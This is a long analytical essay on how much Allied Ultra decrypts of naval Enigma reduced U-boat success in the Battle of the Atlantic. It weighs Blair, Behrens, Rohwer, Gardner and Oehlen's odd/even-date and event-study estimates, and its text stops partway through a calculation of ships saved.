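U-boat tankers were submarines that refuelled other U-boats in mid-ocean. A standard boat could patrol distant waters for only 16 to 20 days without refuelling, but for as many as 36 days with it. Losing a tanker could therefore shorten several patrols. U-118, for instance, was due to supply at least four boats, but American aircraft sank her before she had refuelled any of them.

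The naval historian Clay Blair, quoted in the blog post *WWII Myths* (2012), wrote that the Allies sank nine of the twelve tankers in service in the summer of 1943, including minelayers that doubled as tankers, but that decrypts had helped with only two of the sinkings. He cited the Operations Evaluation Group's study. Many historians have written that decrypts enabled the Allies to wipe out the tankers that summer, which Blair called a myth.

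Blair's count is correct for May to August 1943. The study's main text does not give that figure, but an annex lists each tanker and assesses the relevant decrypts. The Allies sank nine tankers in those months, and the annex rates the decrypts as good or very good for only two, U-117 and U-118.

It is less damaging to Ultra than it sounds, however. Six of the nine tankers were on their way to or from their stations, mostly in the Bay of Biscay. German headquarters did not mention tankers by radio until they reached their stations, so there was nothing useful to decrypt. The proportion looks very different if one counts only tankers that were on station:

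| Tankers sunk | Number | Number that decrypts could have helped to find |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 1943, all | 9 | 2 |
| May to August 1943, on station | 3 | 2 |
| Whole war, all | 16 | 5 |
| Whole war, on station after the Allies regained access to Shark | 8 | 5 |

The study calls these decrypts only a "potential direct means" of finding the boats. On 8 June 1943, U-118 received orders to help a damaged boat, U-758. The Allies read that message on 11 June, according to the Operations Evaluation Group. Russell says that they did not read the boats' own signals of 9 and 10 June until the 13th, though direction finding on those signals had shown that U-boats were active in the area. Luck may also have played a part, because when *Bogue*'s aircraft sank U-118 on 12 June, she was 20 miles behind the carrier, which had apparently steamed past without detecting her.

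The case of U-117 is more complicated. On 1 August, American code-breakers read orders for her to meet U-66, which needed supplies. The boats failed to find each other, and on 6 August headquarters sent them a new meeting place about 55 nautical miles away. Aircraft from the carrier *Card* sank U-117 on 7 August, but the Americans did not read the message with the new location until 14 August. The earlier messages had indicated roughly where to search. But *Card*'s aircraft had attacked U-66 on 3 August, so her crew already had a reason to hunt there.

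The study treats U-117 inconsistently. In a separate calculation, the analysts assumed that a decrypted position put a U-boat in extra danger for only five days, and they left U-117 out of the endangered group because she sank one day after that period. One of Blair's two cases therefore depends on a cut-off that the analysts admitted was partly arbitrary.

That calculation covered the mid-Atlantic from 1 June to 15 September 1943. The Allies sank 2.0 per cent of endangered boats a day, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. The difference is large, but it rests on only five sinkings in the endangered group, and a boat that had just revealed its position by radio was also easier to locate by direction finding.

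The sinking of U-487, the third tanker lost on station that summer, shows how old decrypts could still help. The last useful message about her was 18 days old when aircraft from the carrier *Core* sank her on 13 July. Russell still gives Ultra some credit, because earlier decrypts had shown that the Germans liked to refuel south-south-west of the Azores and that U-487 was heading there. The Operations Evaluation Group likewise noted that analysts who knew the usual pattern could recognise a burst of signals from a small area as a probable refuelling, even if they could not read them.

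"Two of nine" is therefore a fair count of the tankers that recent decrypts might have helped to find, but it does not measure how many would have survived without Ultra. That number could be lower, because *Bogue* might have found U-118 from bearings alone. It could also be higher, because without earlier decrypts the carriers might have been searching elsewhere.

### Putting numbers on the chain

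Suppose that the Allies intercept and deliver every message of a certain kind. They have a 70 per cent chance of breaking it in time, and an 80 per cent chance that the recipient believes it. There is a 50 per cent chance that forces are within reach, and a 60 per cent chance that no other source has already supplied the information. If these chances are independent, the probability that the message makes a difference is:

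0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent

Most such messages would change nothing, but 17 in every 100 could still have a large effect over a long campaign.

In practice the links are not independent. Better organisation may speed up decryption, make commanders more willing to trust the results, and bring more forces within reach. Suppose half the messages arrive in good periods, when the first three chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the rest arrive in bad periods, when they are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, but about 39 per cent of messages make a difference in good periods and 4 per cent in bad ones, or about 22 per cent overall.

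Other connections lower the result. An aircraft that can attack a U-boat can also find one without a decrypt. Suppose the chance of having forces within reach is 0.9 where aircraft are plentiful, but the chance that a decrypt adds anything new is only 0.3. Where aircraft are scarce, the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. If the messages are split evenly between the two kinds of area, the averages are again 0.5 and 0.6, but the overall probability falls to about 10 per cent.

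A historian should therefore estimate the chance that each step succeeds only from cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a decrypt that reached a commander after the battle is no evidence of whether he would have believed it beforehand.

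## Comparing months with and without the intelligence

Routing records rarely include the source of a warning, so a historian who traces decrypts one at a time may never learn how much shipping they saved. A quicker method is to compare losses in months when the Allies could read the U-boats' signals with losses in months when they could not. In the simplest example, Hinsley reported that losses fell from 282,000 tons a month in the spring of 1941 to 120,000 in the second half of the year. At the spring rate, U-boats would have sunk another 972,000 tons by the end of December.

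The estimate of 1.5 million tons saved, which Hinsley repeated, is higher because it allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea. Some allowance is reasonable, since more boats would presumably have sunk more ships, but its size depends on how many of them would have been hunting in the Atlantic. If the fleet had not grown, and sinkings were proportional to the number of boats, sending a third of the fleet to the Mediterranean would by itself have cut losses from 282,000 tons a month to 188,000. Decrypts, escorts and everything else would then account for the remaining saving of 68,000 tons a month, or about 400,000 over six months. This figure is too low, because the fleet did grow, but an analyst could reach either 400,000 or 1.5 million tons with the same assumptions about Bletchley by changing only the assumptions about U-boats.

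Germany also withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic for a time in November, when sinkings fell to 62,000 tons. This explains little of the drop from the spring, because the other five months averaged about 132,000 tons, less than half the spring rate. The effect of better escorts is harder to allow for. American warships began to escort convoys that autumn, although the United States was not yet at war. By October they and the Canadians were protecting convoys in the western half of the ocean, which left the British free to concentrate on the eastern half.

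### The 1942 blackout

Losses rose again during the 1942 blackout. *The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan, 2007) lists 129 Allied ships lost in June, 136 in July and 117 in August. The lack of decrypts may explain only part of the rise, because many U-boats had moved to the American coast after the United States entered the war, and merchant ships there sailed alone with almost no air cover.

Decrypts would probably have saved few of those ships. Bletchley detected the first U-boats heading for America in January, before it lost access, and the Admiralty passed the warning to Washington. Patrick Beesly, a former deputy head of the Admiralty's submarine tracking room, recalled in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) that the US Navy had no equivalent of the Operational Intelligence Centre and made little use of the information. Jürgen Rohwer, who covered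 the German side in the same collection, thought the blackout had only limited consequences before July 1942, because boats off the American coast operated singly and had little need for radio.

Rohwer offered a better measure than total losses, namely the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found:

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat signals | Convoys found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | With little delay | 4% |
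| September to December 1941 | With short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often with little delay | 20% |

This comparison excludes the ships sailing alone off America. It also removes much of the effect of fleet size, because an average of 24 U-boats operated on the convoy route in the second half of 1942, only a few more than a year earlier. In those six months, the Germans found nearly twice the share of convoys they had found in the autumn of 1941, and more than eight times the share they had found that summer.

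U-boats did not mount a serious attack on every convoy they found. In the second half of 1942, groups of more than two U-boats attacked 14 per cent of convoys. Another 20 per cent were found, but most of these escaped, often with the help of direction-finding equipment aboard the escorts. The substitutes for Ultra therefore limited the damage even when they could not keep a convoy clear of a patrol line.

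The increase from 4 to 34 per cent is still seriously confounded, because the Germans were also learning more about the convoys. Behrens (1954) studied this for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, using the captured war diary of Dönitz's command. By the end of 1941, Dönitz knew how often the main convoys sailed and roughly which routes they took. In February 1942, the B-Dienst broke Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, Canadian and American navies used for messages about Atlantic convoys (Syrett, *On the Threshold of Victory*). The Allies lost access to Shark in the same month, so a comparison of 1941 with 1942 measures the combined effect of both changes.

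The B-Dienst's contribution in 1942 is uncertain. Keegan writes that it read the cipher throughout the year and was reading 80 per cent of messages by December. Behrens found that from July to December the war diary mentioned decrypted information about only 3 of 100 convoys. Both may be right, because messages that arrived too late to locate a particular convoy could still reveal the timetable.

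The Allies also made their convoys easy to find by sending them along almost the same route for six months, which Dönitz called "quite inexplicable" in his diary. If the Allies kept to the shortest route because they no longer knew which waters to avoid, the predictable routing was part of the blackout's effect. If they did so to save fuel or time, the routing is another confounder.

### After Shark returned

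During the blackout, an average of 24 U-boats at sea found 34 per cent of convoys, whereas in January 1943 an average of 40 found 20 per cent. The share found per boat fell by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.5. Rohwer attributed the drop to the return of the decrypts.

However, British precautions shut the B-Dienst out of Naval Cypher No. 3 from 15 December until February, according to Keegan. Behrens found a three-week gap, ending on 15 January, when the diary seemed to contain no decrypted information on North Atlantic convoys. The Allies also began to spread their routes more widely in January, and bad weather interfered with several German operations that winter and spring. So within a few weeks the Allies recovered Shark, the Germans lost their own source, and convoys became harder to predict.

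The improvement in January did not last. Syrett gives total Allied losses in the Atlantic as 27 ships that month, 46 in February and 82 in March. Behrens counted losses from the main convoys between North America and Britain over longer periods. His figures can be adjusted for the number of U-boats, measured in U-boat-days (one boat in the area for one day).

| Period | Average U-boats | Convoys found | Ships sunk | Ships sunk per 100 U-boat-days |
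|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1942 | About 30 | 37 of 100 | 123 | 2.2 |
| January to May 1943 | 52 | 38 of 79 | 126 | 1.6 |
| Mid-September 1943 to March 1944 | 26 | 16 of 87 | 14 | 0.3 |

In the five months after the Shark blackout, each U-boat sank about a quarter fewer ships per day at sea than during it. Total sinkings from these convoys still rose, from about 20 ships a month to 25, because there were many more U-boats. The monthly totals alone would therefore suggest that recovering Shark did harm. The decrypts may explain some of the fall in sinkings per U-boat, and stronger air patrols, bad weather and the wider spread of routes probably explain some too. The B-Dienst's recovery from February onwards would have tended to increase sinkings.

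### Spring 1943 as a counter-test

If decrypts were the main influence on the Atlantic battle, its results should have changed little while access to decrypts stayed about the same. The spring of 1943 provides a test. Behrens gives these figures for the North Atlantic:

| Month in 1943 | Merchant ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk | Merchant ships sunk per U-boat sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
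| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

March is the least useful month for this test, because a German cipher change interrupted Allied decryption from the first days of the month until about the 20th. The Allies' worst exchange rate therefore coincided with their worst access, as expected if Ultra was important. But about 60 U-boats were on the convoy routes in the first half of March, perhaps too many to avoid even with prompt decrypts, and the B-Dienst was at its most successful.

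February and May make a fairer comparison. Rohwer found that from 5 to 28 February the Allies usually read U-boat signals within 24 hours. Yet the Germans sank 3.6 merchant ships for every boat they lost. In May the Germans lost almost two boats for every ship they sank. The Allies cannot have gained much from faster decryption between those months, since February's delays were already short. Beesly gives delays of up to ten days for January to May as a whole.

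Most of the change came from U-boat losses, which more than tripled between February and May, while merchant sinkings fell by about half. Of the 60 U-boats lost in those four months, land-based aircraft sank 30, warships 27 and carrier aircraft three. Approaching a convoy had become much more dangerous for a U-boat, and the most obvious explanations are the additional escorts, the new radar and the long-range aircraft that began to close the mid-ocean air gap.

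Convoy HX-228 shows these changes beginning. It left New York on 28 February with 60 merchant ships. On 7 March the Allies intercepted an order for a U-boat patrol line across its path, but Syrett reports that they could not read it until the evening of 14 March. A U-boat sighted the convoy on the 10th, inside the air gap. The destroyer *Harvester* picked up the U-boat's signal by direction finding, and an aircraft from the escort carrier *Bogue* found and attacked it, but the bomb release failed. *Bogue* and her two American destroyers then left because they were short of fuel. Over the following day, U-boats sank four merchant ships and *Harvester*, and the escorts sank two U-boats.

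On 11 March the convoy came within range of Liberator bombers from Northern Ireland. The aircraft patrolled for twelve hours, sighted five U-boats and attacked two more. They sank none but forced the boats to dive, and a submerged U-boat was too slow to keep up with a convoy. The U-boats lost contact, and Dönitz's headquarters ended the operation.

The Allies had no timely decrypt of the patrol line on either day, so air cover changed while intelligence stayed much the same. This is only one convoy, and the U-boats might have run short of fuel or torpedoes before long. But Syrett's account helps to separate why the battle happened from why it ended as it did, which monthly losses combine. Late decryption allowed the battle to happen, since a timely warning might have let the convoy avoid the patrol line. Once the battle had begun, aircraft, radar and direction finding had more influence on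 how it ended.

The counter-test leaves open the possibility that the new forces needed Ultra to achieve May's results, even though a source that stays the same cannot explain why results changed. Beesly credited decrypts with helping the Allies concentrate ships and aircraft around the convoys in most danger. Ultra made the extra aircraft more useful if they would otherwise have patrolled over convoys with no U-boats nearby. Measuring how much more useful would require comparing convoys that received air cover because of a decrypt with convoys that received it for other reasons.

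### The Germans' reading of convoy ciphers

Behrens could make a better comparison for the German side because the B-Dienst often had useful information about one convoy but not about another that sailed in the same month. Both convoys faced roughly the same weather, escorts and number of U-boats. Shark covered all the Atlantic U-boats, so when the Allies lost it they lost information about the dangers to every convoy at once, and convoys cannot be compared in the same way. Oehlen has looked for other differences in access that the fighting did not cause, and analysts have also used simulations.

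Behrens's Study 533 covered 266 convoys between July 1942 and March 1944. It left out 1 June to 15 September 1943, when U-boats were not operating against convoys on this route. Behrens called a convoy "compromised" if the war diary mentioned decrypted information in connection with it. By this definition, 3 convoys were compromised in the second half of 1942, 21 in the first five months of 1943, and 15 after the Allies replaced their cipher in June 1943.

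To measure how well U-boats searched, Behrens used this formula:

C = Q × T × N / A

C is the number of convoys found, T the number of U-boat-days, N the average number of convoys at sea, and A the area of ocean, about 3 million square miles. Q is the area that one U-boat effectively searched in a day. Dividing C by T and N allows a fair comparison between a month with 30 U-boats and one with 60.

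Simply comparing the three periods would be misleading. The Germans had little decrypted information in the second half of 1942, but their search rate against all convoys was highest then, at 2,650 square miles a day. It fell to 2,050 in early 1943, when their decrypts were most useful, and to 1,750 after the Allies changed the cipher. Anyone who looked only at the first two figures would conclude that code-breaking had made the U-boats worse at finding convoys. Behrens explained the figures partly by the Allies' predictable routes in 1942 and the stronger air patrols and bad weather of early 1943. The Germans also sometimes had information on several convoys at once and chose to send nearly all their boats after one.

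Within each period, the effect of the decrypts is much clearer:

| Period | Compromised convoys found | Other convoys found | Ships sunk from compromised convoys | Ships sunk from other convoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1942 | 3 of 3 | 34 of 97 (35%) | 16 | 107 |
| January to May 1943 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 21 of 58 (36%) | 69 | 57 |
| Mid-September 1943 to March 1944 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13 of 72 (18%) | 4 | 10 |

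Over all three periods, Behrens calculated a search rate of 3,950 square miles a day against compromised convoys and 1,900 against the others, so decrypts roughly doubled the U-boats' chance of making contact. Almost all of this effect came before June 1943. After that, the Germans could read only a few kinds of message, such as instructions for ships that had fallen behind, and they found compromised convoys hardly more often than others.

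Decrypts also seem to have led to larger attacks. About 70 per cent of contacts ended in at least one sinking, whether or not the convoy was compromised. But successful attacks on compromised convoys sank an average of 5.6 ships, compared with 3.6 for other convoys. Dönitz wanted as many boats as possible around a single convoy, and advance information gave him time to gather them.

To estimate the total cost, Behrens asked how many convoys the U-boats would have found if they had always searched at the lower rate:

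1,900 × 18,666 × 6.6 / 3,000,000 = 78

They actually found 91. Contacts with uncompromised convoys led to an average of 2.56 sinkings each, so 78 contacts would have meant about 199 ships sunk. The actual number was 263, which is 64 more.

This result depends heavily on the assumed search rate. Against uncompromised convoys in the second half of 1942, the U-boats searched 2,500 square miles a day, and Behrens thought this figure deserved extra weight because so few convoys were compromised then. Applying that rate to the whole study gives 103 contacts and almost exactly 263 sinkings, so the effect disappears. But 2,500 is surely too high for later months, when aircraft kept U-boats underwater much of the time.

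Comparing convoys only with others in the same period avoids having to choose a single search rate. If U-boats had sunk as many ships per compromised convoy as per uncompromised convoy in the same period, they would have sunk about 26 ships from compromised convoys instead of 89. The difference is 63, so a different method supports Behrens's total. About 48 of those 63 ships come from the first five months of 1943, and another 13 depend on a single disastrous convoy in 1942.

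The definition of "compromised" is a bigger problem. The diary recorded operations, so it was more likely to mention decrypts about a convoy that Dönitz had decided to attack. He would have chosen convoys that his boats could reach, and they would have found some of these without decrypts. Boats sent after one convoy also could not search for another, so without decrypts they might have found more of the convoys that in fact escaped. Both points suggest that 64 is too high.

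Behrens thought the estimate was more likely to be too low than too high, because the Germans must have had useful information about convoys that the diary did not link to decrypts. This included the general timetable, which affected where Dönitz put his patrol lines for nearly two years. Behrens suggested that the true loss might have been 100 ships, but did not calculate that figure.

Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic about a week before the Allies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Germans had been reading, at the beginning of June 1943. Losing that intelligence therefore did not cause the withdrawal. The U-boats never again did serious damage to these convoys. When they returned in September, they sank only 0.9 ships for each convoy they found, compared with 3.3 in the spring. The number also fell from 2.7 to 0.8 for convoys that had not been compromised in either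 period, so better Allied defences must explain most of the decline.

In early 1943 the two code-breaking services partly cancelled out each other's work. On 18 February the B-Dienst located convoy ON 166, and Dönitz set a long patrol line to catch it. Bletchley read the order the next day, and the Allies sent the convoy further south. The B-Dienst then found its new position, so Dönitz added a short line to the south-east. Bletchley read that order on the 20th, but a U-boat sighted the convoy before the next diversion went out. According to Rohwer, U-boats sank 15 ships in the six-day battle. If the B-Dienst had been unable to read Allied messages, Bletchley's earlier warning might have been enough to get the convoy past the U-boats.

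### Gardner's case, and the case for Ultra

The historian W. J. R. Gardner, a former naval officer who specialised in anti-submarine warfare, argued in 1999 that Ultra was one factor among several in the Atlantic. According to the publisher's description in Schweitzer Online's *Decoding History*, many histories had credited the result to code-breaking "almost by itself", partly because they lacked rigorous analysis and partly because they neglected the rest of the campaign. Gardner's book therefore covers shipping economics, German strategy, convoy tactics and both sides' technology before signals intelligence. *Derek Law's Bibliography* summarises the book's view of Ultra as useful and very occasionally crucial.

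In *Decoding History*, a review of Gardner's book, Bell (2001) agrees that historians who rushed to add Ultra to their accounts after 1974 often exaggerated its importance. A newly revealed cause attracts attention, while ships, aircraft and radar seem familiar. Accounts written before 1974 had understated Ultra's importance.

The figures for spring 1943 support Gardner. His view fits the second half of 1941 less well, because the Allies had fewer other defences and the U-boats found only 4 per cent of convoys while Bletchley was reading their signals with little delay. "Very occasionally crucial" may understate how much decrypts helped convoy routing that summer, even allowing for the Germans' poorer knowledge of the routes.

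Keegan went further than Gardner's summary, arguing that the Allies could have won the Atlantic battle without the code-breakers. He cited Clay Blair's finding that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, so more than 99 per cent arrived. This is good evidence that convoys were safe on the whole, but the Allies often had decrypts, so it cannot show how many ships would have arrived without them. Blair must also have counted narrowly, perhaps by leaving out ships that had fallen behind, because Behrens found 263 sinkings in about seventeen months on the main route alone.

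Two of the three speakers in Beesly and colleagues ranked Ultra much higher. Kenneth Knowles, who had run the American U-boat tracking room, thought that without it Britain could have been "beaten to their knees". Rohwer ranked it first among the causes of the Allied victory in spring 1943. Beesly called it a war-winner, though not the only one. Like Keegan, he believed the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without it, but he thought they would have won later and with much greater losses.

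Rohwer's ranking relies heavily on March 1943. In the first twenty days of that month, while the Allies were struggling to read Shark, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. He thought that another month or two of such losses might have destroyed the convoy system. But these four convoys were apparently the most heavily attacked, so their 20 per cent loss rate does not represent the whole route. Behrens's figures imply about 16 convoys a month. If each had about 50 ships, as those four did, the 48 ships that U-boats sank in the North Atlantic in March were about 6 per cent of those that sailed.

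## Using differences that the fighting did not cause

Months with and without access to Shark differed in many other ways. A natural experiment reduces this problem because chance or an unrelated rule decides who has the thing being tested. If a coin toss had decided each morning whether the Admiralty could read that day's U-boat signals, days with and without decrypts would have had much the same weather, escorts and number of U-boats. Any consistent difference in losses would then have come from the decrypts.

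Oehlen, an economist, found a German rule that had an effect similar to a coin toss. In Stockholm University's *Meet our job market candidates* (2025), he recalled that this work, done while he was a doctoral candidate, grew out of a few days in the National Archives in London. He digitised 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and matched them with the 676 U-boats that went on patrol in those months. Software read the scans, identified the boat or its commander, and searched for words such as "square" and "degree" that usually accompanied a position. In a sample of 100 messages that he also coded by hand, the software found 82 of 94 U-boats and 42 of 47 positions. It also named six boats wrongly, four of them because it mistook the verb "will" for the surname of a commander, Josef Will.

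### Odd and even dates

Bletchley's code-breakers moved staff and machines to whichever keys seemed most urgent, so checking whether U-boats sank fewer ships on days when the key was broken quickly could give a misleading result. If the code-breakers worked hardest on Shark when convoys were in danger, fast decryption would coincide with heavy losses, and code-breaking would appear to increase losses even if it reduced them.

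Oehlen needed something that changed the speed of decryption for reasons unrelated to the danger. The Germans changed the outer settings of naval Enigma, such as the plugboard connections, every day. They changed the inner settings, including the choice and order of the rotors, only on odd dates and used them again on the following even date. There were 336 possible rotor orders, so code-breakers who had solved an odd date's key had much less to do the next day. According to Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, a bombe could then find the new settings in under 20 minutes if the code-breakers had a crib.

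From November 1943 to May 1945, Bletchley and its American partners took an average of 30 hours to find a Shark key. They found the keys for even dates about 8 hours sooner than those for odd dates. Crypto Cellar Research's *Mediterranean Enigma* (1943), a wartime account, describes a similar gap for the Mediterranean naval key, which changed in the same way as Shark. Code-breakers usually had the first day's settings by six in the morning and the second day's by eight in the evening. These times imply that each key came into force at noon, so the first took 18 hours and the second 8.

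Oehlen then compared shipping losses on odd and even dates in the periods when the Allies were reading Shark or its predecessor. U-boats hit an average of 0.75 merchant ships a day. They hit 0.17 fewer a day on even dates than on odd ones, a difference of 23 per cent, or about one ship for every six even dates. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. U-boat losses showed no similar pattern.

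If faster decryption caused the difference, it should disappear in periods when the Allies could not break the keys. In those periods U-boats still hit 0.12 fewer ships a day on even dates. Oehlen points out that this gap is not statistically significant and that average losses were much higher then, at 1.8 ships a day, so it amounts to only 6 per cent. That is a reasonable answer, but the two gaps differ by only 0.05 ships a day, with a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could easily produce the difference. The percentages differ by 17 points, with a standard error of about 13. The data are therefore consistent with a real effect of decryption, but also with an unrelated two-day pattern. For example, a convoy that sailed every eight days would keep leaving on even dates until a 31-day month shifted it to odd ones.

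The timing also complicates the comparison. If the average key took 30 hours to break, a key for an even date took about 26, so the Allies often could not read that day's messages until the following odd date. They then needed more time to divert a convoy. Some of the benefit of faster decryption should therefore have appeared on odd dates, and Oehlen accepts that his comparison could miss delayed effects. The inner settings also did not always last exactly two days. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, notes that a 31-day month included one set that lasted three. Both problems could have hidden part of a real effect, but they make it harder to explain why the benefit appeared on even dates. Oehlen treats the result as suggestive and bases his main estimate on individual U-boats.

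### Before and after a U-boat revealed its position

His second method, an event study, lines up events from different dates by treating each date as day zero. It then follows what happened before and after, both to those affected and to a comparison group. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with American states that began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The reforming states already had higher divorce rates than the others, but this does not spoil the comparison because an event study compares changes in the rates rather than their levels.

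It does require parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose that U-boats whose positions the Allies learn sink 1.0 ship per 100 days at sea beforehand and 0.4 afterwards. Over the same days, other boats go from 0.8 to 0.9. The estimated effect is:

(0.4 − 1.0) − (0.9 − 0.8) = −0.7 ships per 100 days

The subtraction is correct only if the first group would also have gained 0.1 had the Allies not learned its positions.

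For each day from December 1942, Oehlen compared U-boats whose positions appeared in that day's messages with boats on patrol whose positions had not appeared that day or in the previous five. He followed both groups from five days before that day to five days after it, and adjusted for lasting differences between boats and for conditions that affected all boats on the same day. He kept comparison boats that revealed their positions in the following five days. U-boats reported regularly as long as they survived, so removing these boats would have left too many sunken ones in the comparison group.

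After a U-boat revealed its position in a message, it sank 0.72 fewer merchant ships per 100 days at sea, and the effect lasted for at least five days. The average for all boats was 0.89, so Oehlen describes this as a loss of about 80 per cent of their effectiveness. The Admiralty probably caused the drop by diverting ships away from them. The effect on the U-boats' survival was much smaller. Five days after revealing its position, a boat was 1.1 percentage points less likely to be afloat than one in the comparison group, so the Allies sank one extra U-boat for about every 90 such messages.

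The sinking of U-860 shows how the Allies could use a position. On 9 June 1944 she broke radio silence south of St Helena, and the Allies decrypted her report a day later. An American escort carrier was already looking for her because of an earlier decrypt, and its aircraft now narrowed their search. They found her on 15 June, six days after the report. She shot down the first aircraft to attack and might still have escaped if her captain had stayed submerged. He surfaced to give his gunners more practice, and other aircraft sank her. Her sinking fell just outside the five days that Oehlen measured, so his estimate may miss some successes.

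### Were the revealed boats comparable?

Unlike the odd-even rule, the decision to send a position was related to the fighting. U-boat commanders reported for their own reasons, and Dönitz's staff sent them orders when it suited the campaign. Oehlen's second comparison is therefore less like random assignment than his first, though its results are more precise.

One worry is that boats may have reported just after a success. A boat that has sunk a ship will usually sink fewer over the next few days, if only because successes are rare. The ship's escorts may also have driven the boat away, or it may have used up its torpedoes. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) cites proofs that parallel trends fail when the event depends both on lasting characteristics and on past outcomes. Both conditions may apply here, since boats could report after a sinking and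 Oehlen found signs that the more successful commanders sent positions less often as they gained experience, on about 4 per cent of days early in their careers and 3 per cent after 300 days on patrol.

A few such reports would be enough to produce the result. If the five-day periods before every 100 position messages included a total of 3.6 more sinkings than usual, the average sinking rate before a message would be too high by 0.72 ships per 100 days, which is as large as the whole estimated effect.

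The first of Oehlen's two answers is that he found no clear difference between the groups' trends in the five days before a message. But Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that such checks often miss real differences, and that studies which pass them can be especially misleading. Abadie and colleagues still think the checks are usually worth making, because the checks reduced the average error in their simulations. Oehlen's check would have missed extra sinkings spread evenly over the five days, because they would have left the earlier trend flat.

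His other answer was to remove messages that mentioned a convoy, which excluded most reports of sightings and attacks on convoys. The effect fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. However, this removed just 0.3 per cent of the sample, and about half of the merchant ships lost in the war were sailing alone. A commander could report sinking one of those without using the word "convoy".

The messages also included orders to U-boats. A boat travelling to a new patrol area, or going home short of fuel, might have sunk fewer ships whatever the Allies knew. Oehlen recorded when the Allies intercepted each message and when Bletchley passed it on, so his data could help separate these explanations. If the Allies caused the fall in sinkings, it should be large after messages they read within hours and absent after messages they read a week later. If the boats' own movements caused it, the delay should make no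 difference. Many messages were read very late. Erskine writes that some keys from the summer of 1943 took as long as 26 days to solve.

Revealed boats also tended to be much further west than the others, and may have faced different opportunities and dangers there. Oehlen therefore gave more weight to comparison boats with similar locations, experience and past success. The estimated reduction in sinkings fell to between 0.55 and 0.68 ships per 100 days. Average sinkings were also higher in the reweighted groups, at just over one ship per 100 days, so the reduction was between 50 and 65 per cent. Weighting can't correct for differences missing from the records, such as how many torpedoes a boat had left.

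None of these doubts shows that the effect is false. The effect remained when Oehlen removed each month in turn, and when he counted tonnage or lives instead of ships. It was also similar for large and small ships. But the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest.

### Messages without a position

Some of the benefit that Oehlen credits to decrypts might have come from direction finding. To test this, he looked at decrypted messages that contained no position, such as fuel reports and greetings. He included only boats that had not sent or received a position on the same day or during the previous five days.

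These messages had almost no effect on how many ships the boats sank. The boats' chance of survival fell slightly on the day of the message, but the difference soon disappeared. Direction finding may therefore have helped a nearby ship or aircraft to attack at once, but it seems to have done little to help convoys avoid the boat. This is consistent with its being a limited substitute for decrypts.

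The comparison has two weaknesses. Many of the messages without positions may have been orders from headquarters, which gave direction finders no bearing on the boat that received them. A fuel report could also help the Admiralty estimate how long a boat would stay at sea, even if it didn't change what happened in the next five days. Even so, this is some of Oehlen's best evidence that reading the messages mattered, because it compares decrypts with other decrypts.

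### Did the Allies hold back?

The rate of one U-boat for every 90 positions seems low. The Allies often had nothing close enough to attack with, and many attacks failed. Oehlen argues that they also held back deliberately so that the Germans would not suspect Enigma was insecure.

He describes the choice with a model of two periods. In the first, the Allies decide how many U-boats to sink. The Germans see their losses, which also depend on luck, and introduce a new cipher if the losses are too high to explain without code-breaking. The Allies' best choice is:

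s = H × [1 − β(H − L) / 2φ]

H is the number of boats the Allies would sink if they did not care about secrecy, and L is the number they would sink without decrypts. β is the importance of the second period, and φ is the range over which luck can change the result. Suppose H is 10, L is 4, φ is 12 and β is 1. The Allies should then sink 7.5 boats instead of 10. If φ is 30, they can sink 9, because heavy losses are less suspicious when luck varies more. If φ is still 12 but the war is nearly over and β is only 0.5, they can sink 8.75.

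This could explain why decrypts did more to save ships than to sink U-boats. The Germans knew exactly how many of their own boats had failed to return, but much less about how many merchant ships they should have found. Diverting convoys was therefore less likely than sinking U-boats to reveal that the Allies were reading German messages.

Oehlen tested the idea further by dividing the U-boats into groups:

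| Comparison | Effect of a revealed position on U-boat survival | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More and less successful commanders | 1.9 points lower for the more successful, almost no effect for the rest | Successful boats hunted where escorts and aircraft were close |
| 1942–43 and 1944–45 | Larger effect in the later period | The Allies had more aircraft and better radar |
| American and British zones | Most of the effect in the American zone | The zones do not separate the two countries' forces |

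The difference between commanders is interesting because the Allies tracked them individually. They identified U-188's commander, for instance, from survivors' descriptions of the emblems on his boat. But Oehlen knows of no order to spare the less successful commanders. He also accepts that he can't separate a greater willingness to attack late in the war from a greater ability to attack.

He thinks the difference between the zones is harder to explain by a lack of forces, because British aircraft were based closer to their zone. But he drew the northern part of the boundary at 6.31° west, the farthest east that American forces sank a U-boat. That line passes close to Dublin, so his American zone includes almost all of the open North Atlantic, where British and Canadian ships also fought U-boats. The comparison may reflect the difference between the open ocean and European coastal waters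 more than national policy.

The recollections of Kenneth Knowles, of the American tracking room, are better evidence of a national difference. He said that his British counterpart was very cautious with Ultra, while "we were using ULTRA more aggressively". His account and the secrecy rules together make some restraint likely. Oehlen's figures are consistent with such restraint, but they cannot show how many U-boats escaped because the Allies chose not to attack.

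### From one message to 421 ships

To estimate the total effect, Oehlen began with the ships that the Allies saved by diverting them. He multiplied the reduction in sinkings per boat per day by the six days it lasted (counting the day of the message) and by the number of revelations:

0.0072 × 6 × 7,443 = 322 ships

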